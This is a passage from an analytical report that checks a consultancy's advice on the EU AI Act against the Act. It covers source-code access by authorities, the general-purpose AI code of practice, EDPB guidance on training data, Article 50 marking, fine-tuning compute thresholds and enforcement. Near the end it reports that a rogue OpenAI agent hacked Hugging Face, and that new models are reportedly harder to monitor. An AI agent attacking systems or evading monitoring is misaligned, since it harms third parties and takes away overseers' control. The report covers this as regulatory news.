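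A good contract can prevent much of this. Mondaq's *The Impact of the EU AI Act on AI Reseller Deals* recommends that the parties specify the information and technical access the supplier will provide, limit modifications and uses, and allocate the remaining risks through warranties and indemnities. This advice follows the Act more closely than the banking template does, because it starts with each party's role.

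### What inspectors may see

In January 2025 Kerrigan, Musch and Borrelli published an article in their Expert Series on the powers of market surveillance authorities. According to the firm's summary on LinkedIn, these authorities have a right to see the documentation of high-risk systems and the data sets that developers used to train, validate and test them.

That is correct. Article 74, which the Omnibus did not change, gives authorities "full access" to both, where appropriate through a programming interface or another remote connection. However, the summary omits that access must be relevant and necessary for the authority's tasks, and that the authority must keep what it obtains confidential. It also says authorities evaluate "ethical standards", whereas the Act has them check compliance with legal requirements.

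The summary doesn't mention source code, which many software companies guard closely. Under Article 74, an authority must give reasons for requesting the code and meet two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the system conforms to the requirements for high-risk systems, and it must have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. An authority that suspects the lender's software of treating women unfairly could therefore ask for the code only if the documents, training data and tests did not settle the matter.

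This should only partly reassure suppliers, because Article 74 preserves authorities' general powers under EU market surveillance law, including the power to buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them.

A bank's inspector will usually be its existing national financial supervisor. Article 74 gives that supervisor the job when the AI system is directly connected with financial services, unless the member state chooses another authority. If the bank belongs to the euro area's joint supervision system, the national authority should also send the European Central Bank any findings that may matter for banking supervision.

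The provider must give the supervisor access to documentation and data sets. As a deployer, the lender has to cooperate with the supervisor and can show its logs, but the training data normally stay with the supplier. If retraining the system has made the lender the provider, the supervisor can demand the training data from the lender, which may never have had them. The lender should therefore secure a written right to the supplier's documentation and data before it changes the model.

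## Commentary on general-purpose models and the codes of practice

Musch has published very little on general-purpose models, and the self-assessment list leaves them out. Four texts from around January 2025, only one of which carries his name, deal with these models or with related rules on training data, AI-generated content and staff training.

| Text | Signed by | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn post on the Regulatory Initiatives Grid for late 2024 | The firm | Follow new initiatives, including the code of practice |
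| OneTrust DataGuidance article on training models with personal data | Musch and Borrelli, with Victoria Prescott and Isabelle Strong of OneTrust | Limit, document and delete personal data; check for bias |
| LinkedIn post on Article 50 | The firm | Inform and educate users; deal with harm and bias before deployment |
| LinkedIn post on AI literacy | The firm | Train staff according to their knowledge and role |

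Web searches under Musch's name turn up no comment on the final code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. The AI Summit London lists two sessions for him, both held a month earlier, and neither title mentions the code. He may well have discussed it with clients.

### One code, several drafts

In its post on the Grid, AI & Partners gave "the announcement of the Second #GPAI Code of Practice" (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) as its example of what the Act had set in motion. The document released in December 2024 was the second draft of the first code, not a second code, and the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* announced a third draft for February 2025. A developer who took the post literally might have started work on commitments that the drafters were still changing.

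The finished code explains how to meet two articles of the Act. Article 53 sets the duties of all providers of general-purpose models. They must document how they trained and tested the model, and give companies that build on it enough information to understand what it can and can't do. Their copyright policy must respect rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining, and the Commission has a separate template for the summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk.

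Article 55 contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses, and report serious incidents without undue delay. They must also protect the models and the hardware they run on against cyberattacks.

The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider under Article 53, while the one on safety and security is only for providers of systemic-risk models. This last chapter turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The firm's slide deck gives a figure of 72 hours, which matches none of these deadlines.

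Signing the code of practice is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate tool for showing compliance. A provider that follows it can rely on it until harmonised technical standards exist, while one that does not sign must show compliance in some other way. The Commission can also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. However, Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) warns that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

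### Training models with personal data

The article that Musch and Borrelli contributed to discusses an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The board adopted the opinion in December 2024, after a request from the Irish authority. Orrick's *EDBP Opinion on AI Models and Personal Data Has Implications for Contracts* (2025) lists the three questions the Irish authority asked: whether a model can count as anonymous, whether developers can rely on "legitimate interest" instead of asking people for consent, and what follows if a developer trained the model unlawfully.

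The firm's summary of the article answers none of these questions. It lists purpose limitation, transparency, bias mitigation and data deletion. All four are sensible, but a consultant could have recommended them before the opinion existed. The summary also explains purpose limitation as using personal data "only when strictly necessary", which is data minimisation. Under purpose limitation, a company that collects data for one purpose may not reuse them for an incompatible one. This is often the harder rule for AI developers, who tend to train on data gathered for another reason.

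The advice to delete personal data is also harder to follow than it sounds, because even after a developer deletes the training files, the model may have memorised parts of them and reproduce them on request. The board therefore looks at how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model or obtain it through ordinary queries. If the likelihood is insignificant, the model is anonymous. Gibson Dunn's *Unboxing the EDPB Opinion on AI Models* (2024) welcomes this case-by-case approach, because the board could have decided that a model trained on personal data can never be anonymous, but complains that the opinion is so heavily qualified that companies will struggle to apply it.

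The summary also suggests pseudonymisation, synthetic data and federated learning, which trains a model without collecting everyone's data in one place. These can lower the risk, but none of them makes a model anonymous by itself. Pseudonymised data, for instance, are still personal data for a company that holds the key.

The opinion's third answer is probably the most useful for most of the firm's clients. Under it, a company that deploys someone else's model should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it lawfully, unless the model is anonymous. Orrick sees this as a matter for the contract between deployer and developer. A bank choosing a language model would need to ask about this in its supplier review, but the summary doesn't suggest a question.

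### When AI literacy became enforceable

The post on AI literacy states that Article 4 would apply from February 2025 and that national authorities would start to enforce it in August 2025. The first date is right, but the second is a year too early. According to the European Commission's FAQ, supervision and enforcement start on 3 August 2026.

The mistake may have arisen because DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the chapters on competent authorities and penalties among those that took effect on 2 August 2025, and the firm assumed that inspections would start the same day. Law firms also confuse when a duty applies with when an authority can enforce it. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* gives August 2026 as the date when the rules for general-purpose models apply, but providers of new models had to comply from August 2025, and enforcement began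 a year later.

The wrong date did little harm, because a company that believed the post would have trained its staff in time for a duty that already applied. But it made the matter look more urgent, and the post doesn't mention that Article 99 sets no specific EU-wide maximum fine for breaching Article 4. The practical advice is sounder and still makes sense now that the Omnibus has softened the duty. The firm tells companies to include contractors, to do more than hand out written instructions, and to fit the training to what people know and do.

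### Article 50 and the code on marking

Besides its advice on education, harm and bias, the firm's post on Article 50 calls for detailed disclosures about how a provider's AI operates. The article itself has four main duties, and half of them are for deployers:

- Providers of systems that interact with people must let those people know that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way.
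- Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The call for detailed disclosures is too broad, because a company can tell a customer "this is a chatbot" without explaining how it works. The rest of the advice seems to come from elsewhere in the Act. Article 4 is about educating people, but only a company's own staff and others who operate AI on its behalf. Article 10's rules on bias in training data apply to high-risk systems, and Article 55 requires risk reduction only for the most capable models. Neither of these two articles would normally apply to a start-up with an image generator.

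The post also leaves out machine-readable marking, which is likely to be the hardest part for that start-up. The mark has to be effective, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, so a line of small print under the picture isn't enough.

A code of practice separate from the three chapters for general-purpose models covers the marking of AI-generated content by providers and its labelling by deployers. The Commission published a first draft in December 2025 and planned to finish the code by June 2026. Like the other code, it is voluntary, but the duties in Article 50 bind companies whether they sign or not. Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026) points out that the core transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026 even to systems already on the market.

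The Commission had proposed to give existing generative systems until 2 February 2027 to meet the marking requirement, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Omnibus Package Series*, but the legislators shortened this to 2 December 2026. From that date, an image generator released in 2024 needs the same marking as a new one.

### A company that fine-tunes a model

The firm's clients "develop, use, or distribute AI", according to B2B Marketing Expo. Elite Business Magazine's *AI Partners* describes software that finds large language models and prompts in a client's IT systems, which suggests that many clients use models others have trained. Some will also fine-tune these models, training them further on their own data. These clients need to know whether fine-tuning makes them providers of a general-purpose model.

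Suppose a software company takes a model trained with 3×10^24 operations and uses another 10^22 to adapt it to customer service. Training the original took well over 10^23 operations, the level from which the Commission's July 2025 guidelines normally treat a model that generates language as general-purpose. It took fewer than 10^25, so the Act does not presume systemic risk. The original model's developer has the duties in Article 53, but not those in Article 55 unless the Commission designates the model.

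Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The original model took 3×10^24 to train, so the threshold is 10^24. The software company has used 10^22, one hundredth of the threshold, so it does not become a model provider.

The company wouldn't need to know how much compute the original model took to train. A model normally needs at least 10^23 operations of training compute to count as general-purpose, and a third of that is about 3.3×10^22, more than three times what the company used. On a single Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, 10^22 operations take roughly 7,000 hours. The company would need about 700,000 hours to pass the threshold for the model in the example. Even then, its duties under Article 53, such as documenting the new training data, would cover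 only the modification.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the guidelines containing these numbers are not binding but show how the Commission will enforce the Act. The 10^23 figure is also only an indication. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* gives the example of a model that only sharpens images, which is too narrow to be general-purpose however much compute went into it. A more basic objection is that compute is a poor measure of what a change to a model does, since a short round of fine-tuning can remove the model's safeguards. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, therefore propose combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases risks.

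The company in the example still has duties because of its product. As the provider of a customer-service system, it must tell customers that they are talking to an AI and mark the generated text. If it sold the same model as a tool for ranking job applicants, the high-risk rules would apply from December 2027, however little compute it had used. Its data protection duties don't depend on compute either.

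For a client like this, the code that the firm highlighted in its post on the Grid mostly concerns other parties. Article 53 gives the client a right to information from the model's developer, but neither the post nor the self-assessment list mentions that right.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

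The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself, with access through a programming interface or to the source code. It can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, and it can restrict a model, take it off the market or impose fines.

The AI Office unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is a small staff for a unit that would have to test models from some of the world's richest companies. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement.

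The first public test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, days before the new powers took effect, a rogue OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Commission has since asked both companies for more information about recent safety incidents, according to a news report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

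These questions are several steps short of a fine. In an open letter to EU leaders, the think tank The Future Society and other groups urged the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also argued that the strictest duties depend on what providers report about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to check figures such as compute use and test results.

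None of the firm's typical clients will get such a letter from the Commission, but they could still be affected. If the Commission restricted the model behind a bank's chatbot, the bank would need a replacement quickly, and the exit plan in the firm's outsourcing guidelines would be useful.
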